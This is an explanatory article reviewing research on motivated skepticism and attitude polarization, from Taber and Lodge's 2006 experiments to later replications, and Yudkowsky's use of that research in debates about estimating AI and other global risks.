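# Taber and Lodge's motivated skepticism and judgments about AI risk

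## The 2006 experiments and what they found

In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006), the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge reported two experiments on how people weigh political arguments. The students who took part rated arguments they agreed with as stronger than arguments they disagreed with, and spent longer on the ones they disagreed with. When free to choose, they mostly read sources on their own side. Some held more extreme views after reading both sides than before. The effects tended to be largest among the students who knew most about politics. Taber and Lodge called this pattern motivated skepticism, meaning that people doubt unwelcome arguments more than welcome ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, brought the work into the debate over risks from artificial intelligence by citing it between 2006 and 2008 as a warning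 to people who estimate global risks.

That summary contains three claims that readers often treat as one: people judge arguments by the views they already hold, balanced evidence drives them further apart, and knowledge makes both problems worse. Someone could accept the first and reject the other two, and even the original paper supports some of the claims better than others.

### Reasoning toward a conclusion

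The experiments belong to a line of research on motivated reasoning, which is reasoning steered by a wish to reach or keep a particular conclusion as well as by a wish to be accurate. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda gave the field its distinction between accuracy goals, when a person wants the right answer, whatever it is, and directional goals, when a person wants a particular answer.

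Accuracy goals help, up to a point. In the experiments Kunda reviewed, people who expected to have to justify their judgments relied less on ethnic stereotypes and gave less weight to whatever they had read first. Philip Tetlock found that telling people they would have to justify their judgments reduced bias only if they were told before they saw the evidence. Wanting to be accurate also doesn't help people who lack a better method, or who sincerely believe that a bad method is a good one.

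Kunda argues that people with directional goals, who want to reach a particular conclusion, search their memory for beliefs and rules that would support it. They draw the conclusion only if they find enough support to satisfy an imagined neutral observer. They don't notice that their search was biased, or that they would have found different material if they had wanted a different conclusion. Kunda borrowed the phrase "illusion of objectivity" for this. The need for a presentable justification limits the bias, so people often have to accept conclusions they dislike when the arguments are strong.

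One of Kunda's own experiments shows the kind of comparison needed to demonstrate a motive. Participants read an article claiming that caffeine endangered women's health. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little. Consumption made no difference among men, who presumably held much the same prior beliefs about caffeine but had nothing to fear from the article, or among women when the article described the risk as mild. Most studies lack such a comparison. Smokers who doubt a report on smoking may be protecting themselves, or they may already have believed that smoking was fairly safe, which would give them some reason to doubt a surprising report. Kunda granted that this second explanation, which involves no motive, fits many of the findings.

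### The death-penalty study

The best-known of those findings came from Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979). They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with firm and consistent views on capital punishment, half for and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one concluding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. For each study, the student read a card with only the result, then a second card with the method and some criticisms of it. The students rated how well the researchers had conducted each study, how convincing it was, and how far their own opinion had moved, all on scales from −8 to 8.

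The students' ratings followed their prior views. According to the figures that Guess and Coppock (2020) reprint, supporters of capital punishment rated the study that found deterrence 1.4 for convincingness and the opposing study −1.8. Opponents rated the same two studies −2.1 and 0.1. By the end, supporters reported moving 1.5 points further in favor, and opponents reported moving 1.7 points further against. This shift is called attitude polarization, in which people become more extreme in their original direction after seeing arguments on both sides.

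Retellings of these figures often omit that both camps moved toward the result they had read when they had seen only the bare results and no criticisms. The result in favor of deterrence shifted supporters up by 1.3 points and opponents up by 0.4, and the contrary result shifted supporters down by 0.7 and opponents down by 0.9. Each camp reported moving toward its own side, whichever study it had just read, only after the students had received criticisms. Kunda took this as evidence that people will believe undesirable findings if they cannot refute them. She also pointed out that the experimenters had supplied the criticisms, so nobody could tell from this study whether people would think of objections by themselves.

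A second weakness is that Lord and colleagues measured polarization by asking the students whether they had become more extreme, instead of comparing their opinions before and after the reading. A student who has just judged half the evidence to be flimsy may well feel that the reading strengthened her view, yet give the same opinion of the death penalty as she did a month earlier.

Other psychologists tested for this polarization and mostly did not find it. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993), in *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*, ran four studies using essays on capital punishment and affirmative action. Participants rated the essays in line with their prior views and reported becoming more extreme on capital punishment, but a before-and-after design showed no polarization. On affirmative action, participants did not report becoming more extreme. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects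 of Evidence on Attitudes*, distinguished people who moved from a moderate view to an extreme one from people who started out neutral and formed an opinion. Only the first change is polarization, and they found it real but infrequent. Their data also suggested that people's views change in such experiments because they think about the topic, whether or not they see new evidence. Guess and Coppock write that, among these and later replications, none that measured change directly has found polarization of the 1979 kind.

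By the late 1990s, researchers had good evidence that people rate evidence according to their prior views, but poor evidence that this pushes them apart. The psychologists Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, called polarization a logical consequence of the biased ratings, because people who give more weight to evidence on their side should find that the evidence as a whole supports them. This assumes that people change their minds in proportion to their ratings, but a reader can rate a study as poor and still be a little less sure of his view after reading it.

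Edwards and Smith did more to explain how the biased ratings come about. They proposed that reading an argument automatically calls up a person's existing beliefs on the subject. If the argument agrees with those beliefs, the person evaluates it without searching memory further. If it does not, the person deliberately searches memory for material to undermine it, and counts whatever turns up against it. This model's predictions differ from those of its rivals. If people merely had more facts stored on their own side, they would produce as many thoughts about a welcome argument as about an unwelcome one. If they instead search for ways to refute unwelcome arguments, they should spend longer on them and produce more thoughts about them, most of them hostile.

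Edwards and Smith had 54 Michigan undergraduates read fourteen short arguments, one for and one against a position on each of seven issues. Each argument had a single premise and a conclusion. A computer timed the students' reading, and they then listed the thoughts that had come to mind. They spent longer reading arguments incompatible with their beliefs, argued against them more and rated them weaker. Emotional conviction about an issue changed both the size and the form of the bias. Edwards and Smith left open whether any motive caused the bias, since a habit of checking whatever looks wrong would produce the same behavior.

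### Six predictions

Taber and Lodge took over much of this, including the scheme that Edwards and Smith had used to classify the listed thoughts, and moved it into politics. They wanted to see the whole sequence in one set of experiments, from the choice of what to read through to the change in opinion. In their terms an argument is congruent if it agrees with the view the reader already holds and incongruent if it disagrees. They made six predictions:

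1. Prior attitude effect (other writers say biased assimilation): people rate congruent arguments as stronger than incongruent ones, even when they are trying to be objective.
2. Disconfirmation bias: people spend more time and effort on attacking incongruent arguments than congruent ones.
3. Confirmation bias: people who can choose their reading pick sources that they expect to agree with. The phrase has a much wider meaning elsewhere in psychology, but here it covers only the choice of sources.
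4. Attitude polarization: people who see a balanced set of arguments become more extreme in their original direction.
5. Attitude strength effect: people who feel most strongly about an issue show these biases most.
6. Sophistication effect: better-informed people show these biases more, because they have more material for counterarguments.

The sixth finding made the paper memorable, and it runs against the common hope that education makes people less biased. Kunda held that people reject an unwelcome argument only when they can find something wrong with it. If so, people who know more will find something wrong, and reject the argument, more often.

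### How the experiments worked

The participants were students at Stony Brook University in New York, 126 in the first study and 136 in the second. The issues were gun control and affirmative action, which divided Americans at the time and on which students were likely to have opinions already. Taber and Lodge first measured those opinions and how strongly the students held them. They also gave the students a 17-question quiz about politics. They called the quiz score "sophistication" and compared students in the top third with those in the bottom third. The quiz measured general political knowledge, not reasoning skill or expertise on guns or hiring.

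Each student then did two tasks, with instructions to be even-handed. In the first, a computer displayed only the sources of 16 arguments on one of the issues, such as a political party or the National Rifle Association, and the student chose eight arguments to open. Since the sources made clear which side each argument would take, the choices show what people read when they can largely predict the content.

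In the second task, students could not choose which arguments to read. They saw eight, four for and four against, and rated the strength of each while the computer recorded their reading time. In the second study, they also wrote down the thoughts that some of the arguments provoked. Kunda had noticed that the death-penalty study supplied objections in advance, but here any criticisms had to come from the students. Afterwards, they answered the attitude questions again, which gave Taber and Lodge the before-and-after comparison that the 1979 study lacked.

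### How the students judged and chose arguments

The experiments clearly showed the prior attitude effect, as expected from earlier work. Students on both sides of both issues rated arguments they agreed with as stronger, even though they had been asked to be even-handed.

Better-informed students clearly favored their own side more in their ratings of arguments about affirmative action, but this effect of knowledge was marginal or absent for gun control. Taber and Lodge had not predicted a difference between the topics, and it isn't apparent from the headline result.

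The reading times fit the idea that people put more effort into arguments they disagree with. Students who knew a lot about politics, and students who felt strongly about the issue, spent 4 to 7 seconds longer on arguments against their views than on arguments that supported them, an increase of 25 to 50 percent. But reading time alone doesn't show why they took longer. A person may linger over an opposing argument because it is unfamiliar or because he is giving it a fair hearing.

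In the second study, the students listed mainly objections when they read an incongruent argument. They criticized congruent arguments little and gave them some praise. This removes most of the doubt about the extra time they spent on incongruent arguments, which went largely into refuting them. Edwards and Smith had found much the same ten years earlier with much simpler arguments. Because two laboratories got similar results with different materials, disconfirmation bias is one of the better-supported parts of the paper.

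In the display task, the sophisticated students chose like-minded sources 70 to 75 percent of the time, or for about six of their eight choices. An even-handed reader would have chosen four from each side. Some of this imbalance may have an innocent explanation, since a person could reasonably expect better information from a group she trusts. But the students had just been asked to be even-handed, and most of them surely knew what an even split would look like.

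### The polarization test

To find out whether the students had become more extreme, Taber and Lodge used a regression. Put each student's attitude on a scale from 0 (fully against) to 1 (fully in favor), and plot the later attitude against the earlier one. Then fit a straight line:

later attitude = constant + slope × earlier attitude

If no students change, the slope is 1 and the constant is 0. If students move toward one another, the slope falls below 1. A slope above 1 means that students who began far apart ended up further apart, as polarization predicts.

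The clearest case is the most sophisticated third of the students who rated arguments on affirmative action. The line relating their later attitudes to their starting attitudes had a slope of 1.268 and a constant of −0.148. On that line, a supporter who started at 0.80 would end at 1.268 × 0.80 − 0.148, or about 0.87, and an opponent who started at 0.30 would end at 1.268 × 0.30 − 0.148, or about 0.23. The distance between them would grow from 0.50 to 0.63, even though both had read the same eight arguments, four on each side. A student near the middle of the scale would hardly move, from 0.50 to 0.49.

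This test is fairly demanding in one respect, because a slope of 1.268 requires the later attitudes to have been at least 27 percent more spread out than the earlier ones. The slope of a fitted line equals the correlation between the two attitudes multiplied by the ratio of their spreads, later over earlier, and a correlation cannot exceed 1. Careless answers to the first questionnaire would lower the slope, so they would not produce this result by themselves.

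The test also has weaknesses. A straight line this steep cannot hold at the ends of the scale, because it would predict a score of 1.12 for a student who began at 1.00. A more serious problem is that every student read arguments, so there was no comparison group that read none. If Kuhn and Lao were right that simply thinking about an issue can make people more definite about it, the slope might reflect that thinking rather than biased evaluation. The political scientist Alexander Coppock later criticized the study in *Persuasion in Parallel*.

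The groups are also small. Dividing 262 students between two issues and then into thirds leaves roughly 44 in each group, and the group with the slope of 1.268 had exactly 44. A few students with unusual changes can tilt a line through that many points. For gun control, the slopes were significant only at the .10 level, which means that if there were no polarization, chance would produce a result that strong up to one time in ten. Most political scientists require one in twenty. The convincing evidence of polarization therefore comes mainly from affirmative action, the issue on which Miller and colleagues' participants had reported none.

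The sophistication effect is weaker here than its reputation suggests. On the same task and issue, the least sophisticated third of the students also polarized, with a slope of 1.195. Two of them who began 0.50 apart would have ended about 0.60 apart, compared with 0.63 for the best-informed students. The difference between students who did well on a politics quiz and those who did badly was thus three or four hundredths of the scale. Taber and Lodge concluded that polarization was greatest among students with the most knowledge and the strongest attitudes, and the results across their tasks and issues tend to support this, but in this comparison both groups polarized. The evidence that knowledge matters is stronger for reading times and choice of sources than for change in opinion.

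### When skepticism is reasonable

It can still be reasonable to doubt an argument because its conclusion seems false. A chemist who reads about a perpetual motion machine should look for the mistake. Taber and Lodge accept this. They think skepticism has value and attitudes should have some inertia, since a person who gave way to every new argument would have no stable opinions. In their view, skepticism becomes bias when it makes people unreasonably resistant to change, and especially when it leads them to avoid information. By that standard, the participants' choice of sources is harder to justify than their ratings, and their polarization is the hardest to justify, because the two sides read the same arguments and ended up further apart.

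The first part of this standard requires a judgment about how much resistance is too much, and the experiments do not supply one. Students scrutinized incongruent arguments more than congruent ones, but the experiments cannot show that the extra scrutiny was excessive, because nobody knows how strong the arguments on gun control and affirmative action were. A critic can still fairly object to the easy acceptance of congruent arguments, since an argument can be weak even when its conclusion is true.

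Taber and Lodge say that scientists have the same habit and are harder on findings that contradict their own theories. But unlike the students, they argue, scientists work under external safeguards such as peer review, which puts a paper in front of people who may have good reason to look for its faults.

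## How Yudkowsky applied the findings to global risks, 2006 to 2008

Yudkowsky (2006) discussed the experiments in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, a book chapter on how some of the best-known errors in human judgment might mislead people who estimate the danger from asteroids, engineered viruses, physics experiments or artificial intelligence. He dated the draft 31 August 2006 and wrote it for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection that Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković were editing. He mentions AI only occasionally in this chapter, and wrote a separate one on AI for the same volume.

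One passage in the draft, missing from the published version, concerns AI researchers directly. Yudkowsky wrote that being skilled at building AI does not give someone the skills needed to judge its dangers, and that nobody had told him to study biases when he began working on the subject. He had come across them by accident in a casual online description of an overconfidence experiment, and found the result so hard to believe that he wrote to the author to ask whether it was real. He wanted a curriculum for people who study such risks.

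Both the draft of Yudkowsky's *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* and the version published in the 2008 book cite a paper that Taber and Lodge gave at a political science conference in 2000, not their 2006 article. Yudkowsky wrote that the experiments had confirmed all six predictions. The 2006 article supports a more qualified statement, because its evidence of polarization over gun control was weak and the least knowledgeable students also polarized over affirmative action.

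### How knowledge of biases might do harm

Yudkowsky discusses the experiments under the heading of confirmation bias, a term he uses more broadly than Taber and Lodge do. He begins with an experiment that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Wason told people that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a rule, and asked them to find the rule by proposing other triplets. Someone who guessed "numbers increasing by two" would try 8-10-12, hear that it fitted, and confidently announce that guess. The actual rule was that the numbers had to be in ascending order, and 21 percent of the participants found it. People have no emotional stake in which rule is right, so Yudkowsky calls this form of the bias "cold". Political arguments produce a "hot" form, which he describes as stronger and harder to change. He classes disconfirmation bias, which he also calls motivated skepticism, as hot.

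The first of the three steps in his argument is that two biased people can read the same evidence and move in opposite directions, because each accepts only the favorable part. Suppose that every argument for a claim doubles its odds and every argument against it halves them. Two people read four arguments on each side, one starting at 60 percent confidence and the other at 40. If they are even-handed, they end where they began. If each rejects two of the four unwelcome arguments for faults they would have overlooked in a welcome one, the first ends at 86 percent and the second at 14. Reading more arguments this way would push them further apart.

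Second, a skilled skeptic who uses the skill selectively may change her mind more slowly than an unskilled one. If the reader who starts at 60 percent now meets one welcome argument and five unwelcome ones, and judges them all even-handedly, her confidence falls to about 9 percent. If she finds excuses to dismiss two of the five, it falls to 27 percent. If she knows enough fallacies to dismiss four, it stays at 60 percent. These figures give dismissed arguments no weight, but real readers may give them some.

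The third step follows if people use their knowledge of biases selectively, as they do other knowledge. A person who learns about a new bias can find one more kind of fault in arguments. If she looks for it only in arguments she dislikes, learning about it has made her worse at changing her mind. Yudkowsky tries to catch his readers doing this. He suggests they may object that Taber and Lodge showed confirmation bias themselves, by merely finding what they expected to find. In that case, he writes, "I have actually harmed you", because he has taught them another bias to accuse people of.

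Yudkowsky made the argument more personally in *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People*, published on 4 April 2007 on Overcoming Bias, a blog to which he and the economist Robin Hanson both contributed. He recalls telling his mother that experts who say they are 99 percent confident are right only about 70 percent of the time. He then realized whom he was talking to and hastily added that she should apply this to herself as well. She was delighted and replied, "I'm going to use it all the time!"

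The post also describes a man who learned about overconfidence, concluded that experts could not be trusted, and then made an elaborate forecast of his own without applying the same doubt to it. Yudkowsky told him about disconfirmation bias and about clever people who use their intelligence to defend their mistakes. The next time Yudkowsky said something the man disliked, the man accused him of being one of those people without pointing to any flaw in what he had said. Yudkowsky calls this a "Fully General Counterargument", an objection that a person can raise against any argument, whatever its merits.

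A commenter on *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People* gave an example from a review of Philip Tetlock's book on political forecasting. Tetlock had reported that experts did about as well as chance and much worse than simple statistical extrapolation. The reviewer described these failures at length and then advised readers to think for themselves. The commenter doubted that people who knew less than the experts would do any better. Yudkowsky replied that the typical mistake is to generalize unevenly, treating other people's failures as a reason to doubt conclusions one dislikes but not one's own conclusions.

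Because of these stories, he made it a rule not to mention research on overconfidence until he had explained disconfirmation bias and warned people about using such research selectively. In one lecture he spent thirty minutes on the warning, because listeners who read further would probably not find it in the psychological literature. He followed the same order in the book. The overconfidence results there are tempting to use against an opponent. In one set of experiments, people gave ranges that they were 98 percent sure contained the right answer, and the answer fell outside the range 42.6 percent of the time.

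### What he asks of people who estimate risks

Yudkowsky wanted risk analysts to know about disconfirmation bias because their readers have to take so much on trust. He borrowed the term "trusted system" from computer security, where it means a system that can cause a failure if it doesn't deserve trust. Someone who reads a paper concluding that a catastrophe is impossible, or has a certain yearly probability, likewise trusts that its authors did not look a little harder for mistakes when the equations seemed to be heading toward an unwelcome result.

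An author can misjudge a risk even if every calculation is honest. Suppose a physicist gets an alarming number, checks the work, finds an error and corrects it. The new number is reassuring, so she stops checking. Errors that understate the danger are then more likely to survive than errors that overstate it. Peer review, which Taber and Lodge count among the safeguards of science, helps only partly, because a referee can check the equations in the finished paper but does not see whether the author checked alarming results more thoroughly than reassuring ones.

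Yudkowsky also gives examples of calculations that went badly wrong. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of four to eight megatons and got fifteen, because they had left out a reaction in lithium-7. Lord Kelvin calculated in several independent ways that the Earth could not be as much as 40 million years old. These cases show that careful experts can miss something large, but not that anyone checked selectively. Yudkowsky advises that any committee on a possible physics disaster include someone, preferably a physicist, who knows this history and the research on biases. He doubts that a scholar of biases who cannot read the equations could check the work of physicists who know nothing about biases.

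Yudkowsky also worried about the opposite failure. If suggesting an existential risk were enough to stop a project, and no calculation could outweigh the suggestion, scientists would stop making such suggestions. He thought this would be worse, and admitted that he did not know how to solve the problem. He made the modest recommendation that people who estimate existential risks should know something about biases in general and disconfirmation bias in particular. This is in slight tension with his claim that such knowledge can do harm. His answer was that knowing about biases is still better than not knowing, provided that people watch themselves more closely than they watch others.

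The trust problem also applies to people who think a risk is large. A researcher who has spent years warning about AI may find a high estimate more comfortable than a low one, and may check the low one harder. *Comparative bias*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar point with the example of someone thinking about existential risk who belongs to LessWrong, the discussion site that grew out of Yudkowsky's writing. The post lists biases that would lead him to overrate the risk and others that would lead him to underrate it. Readers can't tell from the list which way he errs unless they know roughly how large each bias is.

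### The warning against diagnosing opponents

Near the end of the chapter, under the heading "A final caution", Yudkowsky warns that any true idea a person finds uncomfortable will seem to fit at least one known psychological error. He therefore wants critics to look for factual mistakes first, and says an opponent's psychology does not matter if there are none. A reader may call a novel about an asteroid strike apocalyptic or naive, but estimating the yearly chance of a real strike requires studying astronomy and the historical record.

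Yudkowsky's example from AI concerns the journalist Joel Garreau. As Yudkowsky read him, Garreau considered slow growth in machine intelligence a more mature scenario than extremely rapid growth. Yudkowsky replied that the speed is a technical question and that "no amount of psychologizing can tell you the exact slope of that curve."

He thought biases were at least harder to abuse than psychoanalysis. To accuse someone of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a detailed story more likely than a simpler one it contains, a critic would normally have to name the details that make the story less likely, which brings the discussion back to facts. But a critic can allege motivated reasoning without naming any such details, as the man who accused Yudkowsky of clever arguing had done. Under a later rerun of the post on LessWrong, one reader commented that he could easily think of several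 biases to pin on any opponent, true or not, but could hardly imagine misusing his knowledge of mathematics that way.

Yudkowsky suggests that more people do not act on existential risks partly because the unpleasantness of extinction may drive them to search harder for arguments that it will not happen than for arguments that it will. He is attributing motivated reasoning to people who are less worried than he is. This is defensible as a possible explanation of their inaction if one already has good grounds to believe in the risk, but it is not itself a reason to believe in the risk.

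Yudkowsky also criticized his own record. He had once believed there was a 90 percent chance that someone would develop AI between 2005 and 2025, with 2018 the most likely year. By 2006 this seemed to him "complete gibberish", and he could not say where the numbers had come from. He blamed his habit of making up detailed scenarios without noticing that each detail made them less likely, which is a different error from disconfirmation bias. He gave up the forecast's precision but did not say that AI would come later. The period has since ended, but nobody can say definitively whether the forecast was right, because he did not specify in the chapter what would count as developing AI.

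### Does learning about biases harm people?

Taber and Lodge did not test whether learning about biases can make people slower to change their minds. Yudkowsky extrapolated that claim from their findings. They gave no lesson on bias, and their quiz tested what students knew about politics, not whether they could name a fallacy. Comparing more and less knowledgeable students also cannot show how knowledge affects a given person, since those who follow politics closely may differ from the rest in other ways. To test Yudkowsky's claim, an experimenter would have to randomly assign people to learn about biases or about something else, and then see how each group responded to evidence against its views.

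The chapter reports mixed results on whether training and warnings reduce bias. In one experiment, people answered questions, received feedback, heard about earlier studies and were given a long explanation of overconfidence. Before this training, the right answer fell outside their 98 percent ranges 34 percent of the time; afterwards, it fell outside 19 percent of the time. The training helped, but they were still far too confident. In another experiment, people judged whether a city had been negligent in failing to prevent a flood. Among those who knew the flood had happened, 57 percent found the city negligent. Among others who had the same information but were also told to avoid hindsight bias, 56 percent did, so the warning made no measurable difference.

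These results do not settle the matter, because the trainees mostly had to estimate quantities that few people have a stake in, such as the number of eggs produced in the United States. Yudkowsky worries about people who use what they have learned to protect a belief they care about.

Research on the bias blind spot, the tendency to think that biases affect other people more than oneself, comes closer to that fear. For *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot*, West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) had people read short descriptions of biases and rate how strongly they and the average person showed each one. People who did better on measures of thinking ability and style had larger blind spots. The researchers also tested for the biases directly, and people who claimed to be less prone to them were generally no better at avoiding them.

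West and colleagues wrote that most cognitive biases are weaker in people with more cognitive ability, with the blind spot as an exception. Some readers wrongly took the paper to mean that intelligent people are more biased in general. In a comment on the LessWrong discussion *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, one reader cited this passage and objected that the journalist Jonah Lehrer had misreported the paper in this way.

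In *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022) repeated and extended this work with two experiments on a total of 1,057 people. Participants again read about biases and rated themselves and the average respondent from 1 to 7. For disconfirmation bias, they gave others an average of 4.81 and themselves 4.47. The blind spot was again larger in people with more cognitive ability, but the correlation was only 0.20 in each experiment, so ability accounted for about 4 percent of the variation in blind spot size. The second experiment also tested participants for six biases. Participants with more cognitive ability showed less of three of them, but this did not explain their larger blind spots.

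Mandel and colleagues also questioned whether the blind spot is a failure of self-knowledge. Participants had just read that people in general show each bias, so they had good reason to rate the average person high, but they had learned nothing about themselves in particular. In the first experiment, 74 percent of participants gave others an average rating above the middle of the scale, while about half gave themselves one. Ratings of others also varied less than self-ratings, as one would expect if people were largely repeating what they had read. An earlier study had found that people rated their parents as about as unbiased as themselves, which fits this explanation, though people may flatter their parents too.

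Yudkowsky's mother behaved much like these participants when she heard about a bias and immediately thought of other people. The studies therefore lend some support to the part of his argument about selective use, though less than the raw ratings suggest. None of the studies measured whether reading about a bias made anyone respond worse to evidence. His rule of giving the warning first is sensible and takes little effort, but neither the 2006 experiments nor the blind spot studies show that people need it or that it works.

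### The debate with Robin Hanson

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and Hanson argued on Overcoming Bias about how fast machine intelligence would grow, the question Yudkowsky had put to Garreau. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to improve its own design might go very quickly from modest abilities to far greater than human ones, and that a single project could get far ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson expected improvements to come from many sources and spread among competing firms, as they had in earlier periods of rapid economic growth. They still disagreed after weeks of posts.

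Both men tried to work out why they disagreed. Hanson thought much depended on whether AI would advance through a few powerful design insights or through the slow accumulation of knowledge, and he saw little sign of such insights in the field's history. He also preferred to reason with concepts that economists had already tested on past growth. Yudkowsky thought Hanson's models ignored the inner workings of artificial minds, treating them much like people but cheaper and more numerous, and so left out what would change once a mind could redesign itself. He added that each of them would have to uncover the real sources of his own belief, since neither could observe the other's thinking.

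These explanations concern evidence and method, and they could account for the disagreement without either man being biased. In 2008 nobody had observed an AI redesigning itself, so their conclusions depended heavily on whether they relied on economic history or on reasoning about the mechanism, and two careful people could choose differently. Counting the objections in their posts would not reveal disconfirmation bias, because each side's task in a debate is to criticize the other. The posts would contain many more objections to the opponent's case than to the writer's own even if both writers had been fair in private. To detect the bias, one would need to know how hard Hanson and Yudkowsky had each looked for faults in their own arguments.

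Econlib (2007) reported a talk in which Hanson said that people who disagree with you are usually more right than you think. On that view, both men had a reason to move toward each other's positions, and if they moved too little, each may have been overconfident in his own judgment. But a person can be overconfident and still examine both sides' arguments with equal care.

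## Later tests of the findings, 2009 to 2026

Taber, Damon Cann and Simona Kucsova followed up the work in *The Motivated Processing of Political Arguments* (2009), an experiment that used eight issues instead of two and varied the format of the arguments. Participants again rated arguments they disagreed with as weaker, whatever the format, and the study also reported polarization. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand cite the 2009 study in *Bayesian or biased?* (2020) as a main source for the idea that the best-informed people are the most biased.

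### Biased judgment and its causes

Later researchers have easily reproduced the biased judgments. In *Confronting Core Issues*, Velez and Liu (2024) asked Americans to name the political issue they cared about most and then showed them arguments about it. Of the written responses, 25 percent were dismissive among people who read only opposing arguments, compared with 9 percent among people who read only supporting ones. Even Coppock, a leading critic of the 2006 paper, accepts that people rate unwelcome arguments lower, argue against them more and tend to avoid them.

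In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock disputes the explanation. He argues that someone with no wish to reach a particular conclusion could behave in the same way. His example is a climate skeptic who believes that only 5 percent of published studies are good. Because she thinks the climate is not warming, she expects a good study to find warming only 1 percent of the time. She has heard that most studies do find it, so she supposes that bad studies find it 95 percent of the time.

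Out of 10,000 studies, she would expect 500 good ones, 5 of which find warming, and 9,500 bad ones, 9,025 of which find it. A study that finds warming then has a 5 in 9,030 chance of being good, or a little over 0.05 percent. Among the studies that find no warming, she would expect 495 good ones and 475 bad ones, so each has a 51 percent chance of being good. She has applied the rules of probability correctly even though she is wrong about the climate.

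Coppock explains the other two biases in the same way. It makes sense to spend more time criticizing a study that is almost certainly bad than one that is probably good. And if reading takes time, it makes sense to pick the sources that seem most likely to be right.

The example shows that biased ratings don't require a motive, but it doesn't rule one out. The skeptic's ratings follow entirely from her starting assumptions, which she may have formed through wishful thinking years earlier. Coppock concedes that a Bayesian account, in which people combine new evidence with prior beliefs by the rules of probability, can fit any pattern of results if one chooses the assumptions freely, and he says the same of motivated reasoning.

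Researchers can separate the two explanations by assigning people to sides at random, so that the sides don't differ in what they already believe. Tyler Hubeny and two colleagues did this in a 2026 study described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?* They gave more than 600 Americans a sham personality test that assigned them to Team Spain, Team Greece or no team. The participants then judged claims such as "Spain has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece". They accepted claims that flattered their own team more readily than claims that flattered the other. Prior knowledge could not explain this, so a motive probably did. But the participants had only just joined their teams and were judging claims presented without arguments, and the result doesn't measure how much of the bias in Taber and Lodge's 2006 study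 came from motives.

The political scientist James Druckman raised a different doubt in *The Politics of Motivation* (2012). He thought Taber and Lodge's study was well run but might substantially overstate how much directional reasoning occurs in ordinary politics, where people can have reasons to want an accurate answer. Taber and Lodge did ask their students to be even-handed, but that is a weaker incentive than having to justify a judgment to someone else, which reduced bias in the experiments Kunda reviewed.

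### Does balanced evidence polarize?

Coppock rejects the 2006 polarization finding itself. His first objection is that the study had no randomly assigned comparison group that read no arguments, since answering the same questions twice could alone change people's answers.

He also points out that the students chose what to read in the display task. A student who opened six arguments from her own side and two from the other could have become more extreme simply by moving toward the balance of what she had read. This is a serious problem for the display task, but it doesn't affect the clearest evidence of polarization, which came from students who all read the same eight arguments on affirmative action. Only the lack of a comparison group counts against that result.

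David Redlawsk and two colleagues ran a similar display task in 2010 but randomly varied how much unwelcome information it contained. Coppock reads their data as showing that small amounts had no detectable effect and larger amounts moved people's views toward the information. Redlawsk's team inferred a tipping point at which motivated reasoners start to change their views. Coppock thinks a simpler explanation is that more information persuades people more.

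His own thesis, parallel updating, is that people with opposed views respond to the same information by moving in the same direction and by similar amounts. In one of his experiments, some participants read a newspaper article by Senator Rand Paul in favor of a flat tax and others read nothing. The article moved both Democrats and Republicans toward the flat tax, by between half a point and a full point on a seven-point scale. It had a similar effect on a separate group of policy professionals, although the Democrats and Republicans in that group started about 2.5 points apart. Such effects are usually smaller, around five percentage points, and only a third to a half remains after ten days.

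Three large experiments by Guess and Coppock, in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, looked for people who moved away from the evidence:

- **Gun control.** They surveyed 2,122 Americans shortly after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando. Some saw results from an invented study showing that gun laws work, some saw the reverse, and some saw nothing. Most effects were close to zero. The clearest was among supporters of stricter laws, whose support fell by about 8 percentage points when they saw evidence against them.
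- **Minimum wage.** Some of the 1,169 participants watched two videos on the same side, and others watched one on each side. Compared with people who had seen both sides, supporters of a higher minimum wage wanted it about $1.70 lower after two opposing videos. Opponents wanted it about $0.60 higher after two favorable ones, though this second result was only marginally significant.
- **Death penalty.** The 686 participants read pairs of studies adapted from the 1979 experiment. Compared with two inconclusive studies, one study on each side raised belief in deterrence by 0.28 points among supporters and 0.30 among opponents, on a seven-point scale. Only the second figure was statistically significant, but polarization would have required the two camps to move in opposite directions.

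Across the three experiments, 23 of 24 estimated effects were in the direction of the information. *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)* later corrected several numbers, including two of the sample sizes, without changing any conclusion.

In one result that fits less neatly, people who watched a particular pair of opposing minimum-wage videos ended up with more widely spread opinions than people who watched videos unrelated to the debate. Polarization would produce this wider spread, but so would persuasion that worked better on some people than on others. Averages can also hide individuals whose opinions moved against the evidence they saw, as Guess and Coppock acknowledge.

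Kunda's caffeine experiment shows that biased ratings and parallel updating can occur together. Women who drank a lot of coffee doubted the alarming article, but Tappin and colleagues point out that these women still substantially raised their estimates of their own risk.

Taber and Lodge had argued in 2006 that earlier studies missed polarization because their materials didn't provoke strong enough feelings, and that people who already hold extreme views have no room on the scale to become more extreme. Velez and Liu designed five experiments to address these points. In the first, each person typed a sentence about the issue they cared about most, and GPT-3, a language model made by OpenAI, wrote arguments for and against that position. The 1,782 people for whom this worked read four supporting arguments, four opposing ones, or two of each. The researchers also told some of them to focus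 on the truth and others to focus on what the arguments meant to them, given their beliefs.

Mixed or opposing arguments did not make people's views more extreme than supporting arguments did. A second experiment, with a week between the first questionnaire and the arguments, had the same result. Certainty either fell or stayed the same. Participants in both experiments showed disconfirmation bias, the supposed cause of polarization, but did not polarize.

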